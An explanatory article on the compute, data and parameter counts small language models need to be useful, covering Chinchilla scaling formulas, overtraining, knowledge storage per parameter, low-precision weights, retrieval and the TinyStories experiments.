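# How Much Compute and Data Small Language Models Need to Become Useful

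## What small language models are and what counts as useful

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. It can write a story or answer a question by picking one piece after another. A small language model is one compact enough to run on a laptop or a phone instead of in a data center. There is no agreed cutoff for "small." According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?*, recent small models have at most around 10 billion parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. The question of how little is enough is most pressing between roughly one million and three billion parameters, and the answer depends on what the model has to do and how its developers train it.

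### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size, N, is the number of parameters it has. A model with 1.3 billion parameters takes up 2.6 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits each, a technique called quantization, reduces this to 0.65 gigabytes but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, measured an average of about 4.57 bytes of English per token for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models. At that rate, 26 billion tokens are about 119 gigabytes of text. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens a model processes during training, so a text it processes three times counts three times.

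Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, since e³ is about 20.

### The stages of training

Pretraining runs the model through a large body of general text and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss. Nobody has to label the text, since the right answer is always the next token. The result is a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet suited to practical use. It continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

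Mid-training is a late, shorter stage of pretraining on selected data such as mathematics, code and instructions. The mixture of data can also change several times during pretraining. For example, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages, each with different shares of web text, mathematics and code.

In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum. Van Duijn and colleagues consider fine-tuning on examples especially important for smaller models.

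Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The student may imitate the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the correct token alone because they also indicate which wrong tokens were nearly right. Meta and Google trained the small models in their Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 families this way, according to the online notes *Pre-training Small LMs*. The student may instead train on text the teacher has written, which is one form of synthetic data.

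### How much compute training takes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual method for estimating it comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and has three steps.

When a standard transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2N operations for the forward pass, which produces the prediction. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. For every layer it needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward one: the first carries the error back to the layer below, and the second gives the correction to the layer's own parameters. That adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over D tokens:

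C ≈ 6 × N × D

The table applies the formula to three cases. The times are for one Nvidia A100 chip running at 35% of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, as *Pre-training Small LMs* assumes.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens seen (D) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 20 | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 21 days |
| 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 39 | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 42 days |
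| 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | about 6,500 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | about 33 years |

The middle row is phi-1, Microsoft's 2023 code-writing model, and the bottom row is the largest version of Hugging Face's SmolLM2. The SmolLM2 model has less than a third more parameters than the model in the top row, but training it took about 550 times as much compute. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute was used to train a small model.

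The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. For a one-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens at a time, the fuller formula in *Pre-training Small LMs* adds about a quarter to the total. The simpler formula also leaves out the compute used by a teacher model in distillation. If a 27-billion-parameter teacher supplies probabilities for every token that a 2-billion-parameter student sees, the teacher's forward passes (2 × 27 billion operations per token) take 4.5 times as much compute as training the student (6 × 2 billion). Distillation can seem to need little compute because the teacher already exists and its compute is counted elsewhere.

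### The compute-optimal ratio

The 20 tokens per parameter in the top row refers only to the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated this split by training over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. One of its three methods compared models of many sizes trained with the same amount of compute. The largest models were trained on too few tokens and the smallest lacked capacity, so loss was lowest at a size in between. As the compute budget grew, the best size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, which kept their ratio near 20. For a model with one billion parameters, the estimated optimum was 20.2 billion tokens and 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

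Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model built to test the rule, used the same training compute as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. It scored 67.6% on the exam-style test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The rule's ratio of training tokens to parameters is now named after Chinchilla.

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper's parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, up to 15.2% apart, and found a ratio of about 20 under all three. How parameters are counted matters more for small models, because the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each vocabulary entry, can make up much of the model. In the smallest model in the Chinchilla study, a table of 32,168 entries with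 512 numbers each accounts for about 16 million of the 44 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left embedding tables out of their parameter count, N.

The best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. That figure came from a particular family of models, tokenizer and mixture of data, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that better data favors a lower ratio. Wang (2026) reports a ratio of about 10.5 for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open training program. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models that divided text into coarser or finer units, and found that the best amount of data per parameter stayed nearly constant when measured in bytes, but not in tokens. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, it was about 60 bytes, or roughly 13 ordinary English tokens. A range of 10 to 20 tokens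 per parameter is probably the safest estimate, and the difference hardly matters for small models because most developers train them on far more data.

### Why developers overtrain

Overtraining means training a model on many more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute spent. Developers do this on purpose because the compute needed to run a model depends on its size, not on how long it was trained. Running a model takes only the forward pass, which is 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. Running it therefore uses as much compute as training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the top row, that point comes at 78 billion tokens.

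*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much compute developers can save by training a smaller model for longer. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, training a 7-billion-parameter model until it matches that quality cuts total compute by 17%. Memory is another reason to choose the smaller model, since the larger one may not fit on a phone with little memory.

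Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss kept falling, but each further reduction took exponentially more text. They tested larger models only up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, well short of the 6,500 in the bottom row. Developers have still moved quickly to higher ratios. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected the published figures for 257 base models. The median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters, all of them used for every token, had trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the Chinchilla ratio.

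### Five levels of usefulness

A low loss is not yet a useful model. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, could predict a model's average error over 17 tasks from its loss, but found individual tasks much harder to predict. Anyone asking whether a model is good enough has to name the job. Five levels cover most of what people ask of small models:

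1. Fluent text in a narrow domain. Example: a three-paragraph children's story in simple words, with correct grammar and the same characters at the end as at the start.
2. Better-than-chance answers to general questions. Example: picking the right one of four answers to a school science question more often than a guesser would.
3. Following instructions. Example: summarizing an email in two sentences without mentioning any names.
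4. Doing one task reliably after fine-tuning. Example: sending each incoming customer message to the right department.
5. Multi-step reasoning and tool use. Example: finding a fault in a program by opening files, changing the code and running the tests.

The second level is a low bar, but very small models still often miss it. Gadre and colleagues found that a 154-million-parameter model, trained on as many as 99 billion tokens, beat chance by at least ten percentage points on 17 of 46 tasks. A model that clears this bar can still score far below human experts. On MMLU, guessing gives 25%, and Hoffmann and colleagues list 34.5% for the average human rater and 89.8% for experts.

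The list is only roughly in order of difficulty. A model fine-tuned to sort messages doesn't need to know chemistry, and it may sort them well even if it has to guess on most exam questions. Multi-step work is hard because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

### The tests that recur

- MMLU: four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school chemistry to international law.
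- ARC: multiple-choice school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set (an unrelated test with the same initials uses visual puzzles).
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH: high-school competition problems with written-out answers.
- AIME: a harder American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- HumanEval: short Python functions to write from a description, with automatic tests to check them.
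- SWE-bench Verified: real faults in open-source software, each of which the model must repair with a change to the code.

Scores on these tests are not comparable with one another. A model that scores 27% on MMLU has done barely better than guessing, while 27% on AIME would require real mathematical ability, because guessing there scores close to zero. Results for code and mathematics are often reported as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so a model's pass@10 can be much higher than its pass@1. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also inflate any score.

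### Thresholds and the evidence for them

A usefulness threshold is the smallest combination of parameters, tokens and compute at which a given recipe reaches a stated score on a stated task. The recipe is everything else developers choose: the selection and order of the data, the training objective, the architecture, distillation and fine-tuning. Without a task, a score and a recipe, the question "how small can a model be?" has no definite answer. Even with all three fixed, minimizing parameters and minimizing training compute are different goals, because overtraining lets a smaller model reach the same score but uses more compute. A token count is also an incomplete measure of data, because two bodies of text with equally many tokens can differ in repetition, noise and relevance, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses.

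Scaling formulas predict loss at untested model sizes and training budgets, and capacity measurements estimate how much information a given number of parameters can store. Both help estimate how much compute and data a model needs to become useful, but neither directly measures performance on a particular task. Scaling formulas can also be wrong outside the range of training runs used to fit them. When Sardana and colleagues fitted curves only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, the curves overestimated the benefit of extra text at much higher ratios.

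Controlled experiments change one factor and hold the others fixed, so they can establish a cause. Researchers usually run them on tiny models or simplified text to limit costs, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language. Ablations apply the same method to a full training recipe. Developers retrain a model with one ingredient removed or replaced to learn what that ingredient contributed at that model size and in that mixture.

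A single carefully built or very low-budget model that reaches a score shows that its resources are enough, unless the score came from test data in the training set. The true minimum may be lower. A model that falls short shows much less, because a better training recipe might have succeeded at the same size.

Comparisons of released models cover the widest range of sizes and tasks, and they include the models people use. But any two released models usually differ in size, training tokens, data and post-training all at once, and companies seldom publish every detail, so a gap between two scores rarely has one identifiable cause.

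## Limits set by scaling formulas and storage capacity

A small model is limited on any task by the lowest loss it can reach and the amount of information it can store. Researchers estimate the lowest loss by fitting a formula to the results of many training runs. They estimate storage capacity by training models on artificial data whose information content they know exactly.

### The loss formula

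Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their 400-odd training runs in one equation, which most later work on the subject has reused:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted to the measured losses.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next, so E stands for the unpredictability of the text itself.
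- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, even with perfect training.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

More text shrinks only the last term. As D grows, the loss of a model with N parameters approaches E + A/N^α but cannot fall below it.

### A worked example for 1.3 billion parameters

*Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original runs from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these constants to a 1.3-billion-parameter model and to models half and a quarter of its size.

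| Parameters | Tokens seen | Size term (A/N^α) | Data term (B/D^β) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.326 | 0.323 | 2.47 |
| 1.3 billion | 11 trillion | 0.326 | 0.035 | 2.18 |
| 1.3 billion | unlimited | 0.326 | 0 | 2.14 |
| 650 million | 63 billion | 0.415 | 0.234 | 2.47 |
| 650 million | unlimited | 0.415 | 0 | 2.23 |
| 325 million | 380 billion | 0.528 | 0.121 | 2.47 |

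At 20 tokens per parameter, limited parameters and limited text raise the model's loss by about the same amount. A loss of 2.47 is equivalent to choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens, and unlimited text would reduce that number to 8.5.

Halving the model to 650 million parameters means it needs 2.4 times as much text to reach the same loss, but each token takes half the compute, so training compute rises by only about 20%. Halving it again, to 325 million parameters, takes nearly 15 times the original text and 3.7 times the original compute. Below about 180 million parameters, no amount of text is enough to reach that loss.

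The trade also gets worse the longer the larger model trains. Once a 1.3-billion-parameter model has trained on about 890 billion tokens, its predicted loss is below 2.23, which is lower than a model half its size could reach with any amount of data. That is about 680 tokens per parameter, fewer than developers now typically use.

### How firm the constants are

The original constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. Their paper also rounded β to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The resulting formula put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, while their other two methods put it at about 20. The refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* gives a ratio consistent with those two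 methods.

For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the original and refitted constants both predict a loss of 2.47 after 26 billion tokens. With unlimited text, the original constants predict 2.02 and the refitted ones predict 2.14. The predictions diverge outside the range of the training runs used to fit the constants.

The curve that Sardana and colleagues fitted only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter has the same problem on a larger scale. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, that curve and their curve for all runs both give a loss of about 2.7. With unlimited text, the restricted curve gives about 1.5 and the full one about 2.2. These values are rough because the published exponents have only two decimals. Offsetting a halving of the model takes 1.7 times as much text under the restricted curve and 3 times as much under the full one. None of their curves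 fitted the longest runs of their 150-million-parameter model well, so a single formula of this shape may not cover both very small and larger models.

Newer fits tend to have smaller exponents. Sardana and colleagues got α = 0.18 and β = 0.24 from all their runs, and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports 0.205 and 0.236 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Doubling the parameters reduces the size term by 13% when α is 0.205, compared with 21% in the refit of the original runs.

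Some of this disagreement comes from how the formulas are fitted. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit them at least as well as those the standard procedure found. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between equally good fits.

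If every model in a set of training runs uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, so researchers cannot tell which of them lowered the loss. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out how widely this ratio must vary to separate the effects of N and D. Of 24 published sets of runs, 13 failed their test. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs passed, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

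The way researchers count parameters also affects the constants. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised or lowered the parameter count of every model in the Chinchilla data by up to 40 million, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or leaving out an embedding table might change the count by roughly that much.

The formula is therefore most trustworthy near the sizes and ratios that researchers have tried. It is reasonable to estimate that halving a compute-optimal 1.3-billion-parameter model means training on two to three times as much text to reach the same loss. The limit of 2.14 is much less certain, because the form of the equation guarantees some limit and no experiment has reached it. Loss values also depend on the tokenizer and the test text, and the formula does not predict the loss at which particular abilities appear.

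### How many facts fit in a parameter

Loss averages over everything in a text, including grammar and common phrases. To measure factual knowledge alone, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on short biographies of fictional people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a working city determined by the employer. The biographies stated each fact using a sentence pattern chosen from 50.

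Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how much information they contained. There were about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of attributes (counting a randomly assigned pronoun), so describing one person, apart from the name, takes log₂ of that number, or 47.6 bits. The researchers then added up each model's loss over only the words that carried facts to measure how many of those bits it had stored. The result for each person ranges from zero, if the model assigns equal probability to every possibility, to 47.6 bits, if it has zero loss on that person's details. Dividing the total for all people by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

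When models saw each fact 1,000 times during training, the best stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Changing the model's depth or width made little difference, as did even removing the feed-forward layers, which many think hold most of a model's facts. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the people in the training biographies, but this depended on having seen each biography worded in different ways. Models that had seen only one version could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it.

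With 100 presentations per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were also junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much, or about 0.05 bits per parameter. Presenting the useful facts 1,000 times brought this back to about 0.8 bits. Putting a special token, much like a website's name, in front of every useful passage worked nearly as well and took much less compute. With 100 presentations, it cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold, because the models learned on their own to prioritize text with this marker.

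At 2 bits per parameter, a 1.3-billion-parameter model could hold 2.6 billion bits (325 megabytes), enough for roughly 50 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and the model could store a little under a fifth of that upper estimate.

Filling the model's storage capacity would take a lot of training. Showing it 50 million biographies 1,000 times each, at about 70 tokens per biography, takes 3.5 trillion tokens, or 2,700 per parameter. Reaching half the capacity, with each biography shown 100 times, takes about 180 billion tokens. This is one reason to train small models far past the compute-optimal point, although ordinary text repeats famous facts much more often than obscure ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) finds that recall of obscure facts follows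 parameter count in released models too.

### Memorizing random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained GPT-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. Because random strings have no patterns, a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

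Morris and colleagues measured how much each trained model had memorized by calculating how many fewer bits it took to encode the training strings using the model's predictions. As they added training strings, this total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.3 billion parameters would memorize about 4.7 billion bits, or 585 megabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the capacity tests were at least 65 times smaller.

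The two experiments count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models must also learn English sentences and connect each fact to a name in many wordings. Morris and colleagues count every bit of the training data that the model makes easier to predict, even if it can't be used to answer a question. They also trained for longer, on about two billion strings in total, so each string in a set of one million appeared around 2,000 times. With eight million strings, each appearing only about 250 times, one model stored little more than half as much, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about repetition.

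Both numbers can vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the Morris method to random labels and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter across 96 runs. Two bits per parameter is the better guide to how much knowledge a small model can store, though the true figure is probably lower for ordinary web text.

At a loss of 2.47, 26 billion training tokens contain about 93 billion bits that the model fails to predict, about 20 times the 4.7 billion bits it could memorize. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, and started to get better at predicting new text only when the data exceeded that capacity. A small model can therefore have good grammar and general skills despite its limited storage, because these don't require it to remember each passage.

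### Teaching a small model particular documents

A company may want a model to know a few hundred of its own documents. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Mixed Training* with 265 stories totaling about 1.75 million tokens. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions about the stories, and a 70-billion-parameter model to write answers with explanations and new versions of the stories. They then trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on this generated text. The goal was for each model to answer questions about the stories from memory as accurately as it had before this training, when it could look up passages.

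| Model size | Synthetic text needed, relative to the original | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 813 times | 1.4 billion |
| 4 billion | 177 times | 310 million |
| 8 billion | 142 times | 250 million |
| 14 billion | 102 times | 180 million |

The researchers trained these four models on at most 88 million tokens, about 50 times the original text, and extrapolated the trend beyond that. The figure of 813 is therefore a projection to 16 times more text than the smallest model was trained on. The ordering of the sizes is more reliable than the exact ratios.

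Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on its 1.4 billion tokens takes about the same compute as training the 14-billion-parameter model on its 180 million, by the 6 × N × D rule. The small model's disadvantage is the compute needed to generate its training text, since the 70-billion-parameter generator has to produce about eight times as much.

Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger models' greater storage capacity. Total capacity can't fully explain it, because at 2 bits per parameter the smallest model could hold 3.4 billion bits, hundreds of times what 1.75 million tokens of fiction contain. Earlier training may already have filled most of that space, or small models may learn less from each passage.

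### Low-precision weights

All these figures treat the parameter as the unit of size, but parameters can take up very different amounts of memory. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' 16-bit weights to 8 bits and found no loss of stored facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. For a fixed 2.6 gigabytes of memory, their results work out as follows:

| Weight format | Parameters that fit | Facts stored per parameter | Total facts stored |
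|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.3 billion | 2 bits | 2.6 billion bits |
| 8-bit | 2.6 billion | 2 bits | 5.2 billion bits |
| 4-bit | 5.2 billion | 0.7 bits | 3.6 billion bits |

When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the models' storage capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Much lower precision is now practical. In July 2026 the company PrismML released two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), each weight is −1, 0 or +1 in the ternary version and −1 or +1 in the 1-bit version. Groups of weights share a 16-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 1.71 bits per weight in the ternary version and 1.125 in the 1-bit version. The files are 5.9 and 3.9 gigabytes. The smaller one runs on an iPhone 17 Pro and takes up about as much memory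 as a 16-bit model with two billion parameters.

The 1-bit version kept 96% of the original's score in mathematics and 88% in the combined knowledge and reasoning category. It averaged 76.1 over 15 tests, compared with 85.0 for the original. Its tool use score dropped from 80 to 66 in PrismML's own table, although PrismML describes tool use as staying within a few points of full precision.

A 1-bit model with 27 billion parameters takes up little memory but is otherwise a large model. The full-precision original had to be trained first, and the 1-bit version still uses all 27 billion weights for every token. At 1.125 bits per weight, it cannot store 2 bits of facts per parameter, but it can still store far more in total than a two-billion-parameter model that takes up the same space. File size is therefore a better measure than parameter count when memory is the constraint, though parameter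 count is still the right measure for training compute.

### Retrieval instead of storage

A small model that can't store enough facts could look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The storage limit would then matter much less, if the model can use those passages well.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They set aside other text from the same source as a searchable collection and gave each model the five best passages for every question. A fairly small collection typically gave 91% of the largest improvement. It held one token per model parameter, or about 6 gigabytes of text for a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

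Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more in larger ones. A passage about the right subject can raise the probability of several answers at once, and the model still has to identify which one the passage supports.

For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching the text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that searching unseen text gave. Much of the benefit therefore came without new facts, because the models could not fully recall or use the relevant passages from their training text unaided.

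Singh and colleagues also compared the value of a token in the searchable collection with its value in the training set. Text was more useful for training below about 5 training tokens per parameter, but above that, each searchable token could replace more than one training token. Nearly all small models in use were trained on far more than 5 tokens per parameter. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to search and to read the extra passages. It also measures the probability of the correct answer, the measure more favorable to small models.

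Retrieval and training also work well together. When Han and colleagues combined them in 8-billion-parameter models, scores across three sets of documents averaged 5.9 percentage points higher than with retrieval alone. They did not report this test for their 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The search program can be larger than the language model that uses it. Both studies used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find passages, and Han and colleagues used a second Qwen3 model of the same size to rank them. A 1.3-billion-parameter model combined with search models of that size is no longer a small system, and neither study shows how much of the benefit would remain with a search program small enough for a phone.

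## Experiments with very small models and simplified language

Several experiments have simplified the training text to find out how much smaller a model can then be, whereas scaling formulas and capacity measurements are based on a fixed training text.

GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small, which have about 125 million parameters each and were trained on large collections of ordinary text, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023), two Microsoft researchers, asked whether such models are too small for English itself or whether the wide range of subjects in their training text overwhelms them. They tested this with English text that covered little beyond what a small child knows.

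### Two million stories for a three-year-old

Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, a program picked one of each at random, such as "thunder", "decorate" and "ancient", and asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to use all three in a short story that a three-year-old would understand. Each prompt also required randomly chosen features, such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. This randomness was needed to vary the stories. Eldan said in Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* that without it, about a fifth of GPT-4's stories for four-year-olds were about children at the park being scared of the slides.

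The TinyStories dataset contains about two million stories, or roughly 450 million tokens. A second version, TinyStories-Instruct, puts instructions before each story. These can be words or a sentence to include, features the story should have, a summary, or a mixture of these.

The models had 1 to 12 layers and widths of 64 to 1,024, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. They had about 1 million to 80 million parameters. Those with up to 35 million took at most 30 hours to train on one Nvidia V100 chip. By the 6 × N × D rule, training an 8.3-million-parameter model for one pass over the stories takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio.

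To grade the models, the researchers wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stopped mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. They told GPT-4 that a student had written the ending and asked it for a general assessment, then for marks out of ten. For the Instruct models, GPT-4 also judged how well the story followed the instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity | Instructions |
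|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64 | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 | 4.34 |
| TinyStories, width 128 | 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 | 6.87 |
| TinyStories, width 256 | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| TinyStories, width 512 | 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 | 8.05 |
| GPT-Neo small | 125 million | 5.27 | 4.22 | 3.34 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 | – |
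| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 | – |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 | 9.31 |

All four TinyStories models in the table have eight layers. The one with 8.3 million parameters beat GPT-2 large, a model more than 90 times its size, in every category.

### What appeared at which size

Good grammar appeared before other abilities, both as models grew and as training went on. The one-million-parameter model already scored 6.14 for grammar but could barely continue a story. Given an opening in which a mean-looking man wants to take a girl's cat, it had the girl say over and over that she wanted to be his friend. Consistency improved most between 1 million and 2.5 million parameters. Models of a few million parameters often wrote fluent stories, but some endings still made little sense, and Eldan and Li describe the output as consistently coherent only at around ten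 times that size.

Creativity improved most slowly. No TinyStories model scored above 7.13, well short of GPT-4's 8.21.

Following instructions depended on depth. A one-layer model of width 1,024 scored 6.09, and adding a second layer raised the score to 8.04. The eight-layer model with 2.5 million parameters scored 6.87, higher than the one-layer model, with about an eighth as many parameters. Factual knowledge seemed to depend more on width. When a character asked what language people speak in France, his mother answered "English" in the 28-million-parameter model's text and "French" in the text from a wider model with four layers and 33 million parameters.

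To check whether these models were copying their training stories, Eldan and Li cut 100 of those stories short and had the models finish them. The new endings were usually very different from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. One model also followed a combination of instruction types that the researchers had kept out of its training set. Eldan and Li could not rule out that the models reuse familiar plots with new details.

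The parameter counts of these models depend on whether embeddings are included. Eldan and Li say they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens, which would make the embedding table small. But Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, count 68 million parameters in the model released as TinyStories-33M, because its table has 50,257 entries. Their own models have a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens and 1.25 million to 35 million parameters, including embeddings. They report that these models lower the smallest known size for a model that writes grammatical English, so the finding that very small models can do this holds even when embeddings are counted.

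### Predictable stories and a friendly grader

One objection is that text written by a language model is unusually easy to predict. Finke and colleagues found that 59% of TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". The 28-million-parameter model reached a loss of 1.20 on the stories, which is like choosing among about three equally likely tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 12 equally likely tokens for a compute-optimal 1.3-billion-parameter model on ordinary text. The comparison is rough because the tokenizers differ, but the stories are clearly much easier to predict.

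Finke and colleagues responded with two million more varied stories. Their prompts to GPT-4o-mini specified a topic, a theme, a style, and the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase appeared in only 7.5% of the stories, and very small models could still learn from them, so repetitive openings were not essential. But a language model wrote these stories too. Part of the improvement over TinyStories also came from the tokenizer, since switching from GPT-2's tokenizer to a smaller one raised a model's coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100.

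GPT-4's grades are open to a similar complaint. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 may give higher grades to models it helped train, and that he would have liked to see human grades as well. He did not think this would affect comparisons among models trained on similar stories. The loss figures support his view, since they don't depend on a grader and improved along with the scores.

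The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker because, as Timothy Nguyen of DeepMind pointed out, GPT-2 was trained on very different data. He added that a toddler trained only on toddler tasks might beat an adult at them. The table is good evidence that a tiny specialized model can beat a much larger general-purpose model at its specialty, but it provides little evidence about which model has the better command of English.

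### Shrinking the vocabulary of human writing

Experiments that use human-written text and tests with fixed answers avoid both problems. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023) took a vocabulary of 21,000 words from transcripts of adults talking to children. They then searched Wikipedia, books and web pages for sentences and passages that used only those words, and collected about 1.1 billion tokens.

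The researchers trained more than 70 encoders on this text, most with 1 million to 20 million parameters. An encoder learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Developers can fine-tune it to classify sentences, but it is not designed to write stories. The researchers fine-tuned their encoders on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and compared each one with an otherwise identical model that had not been pretrained.

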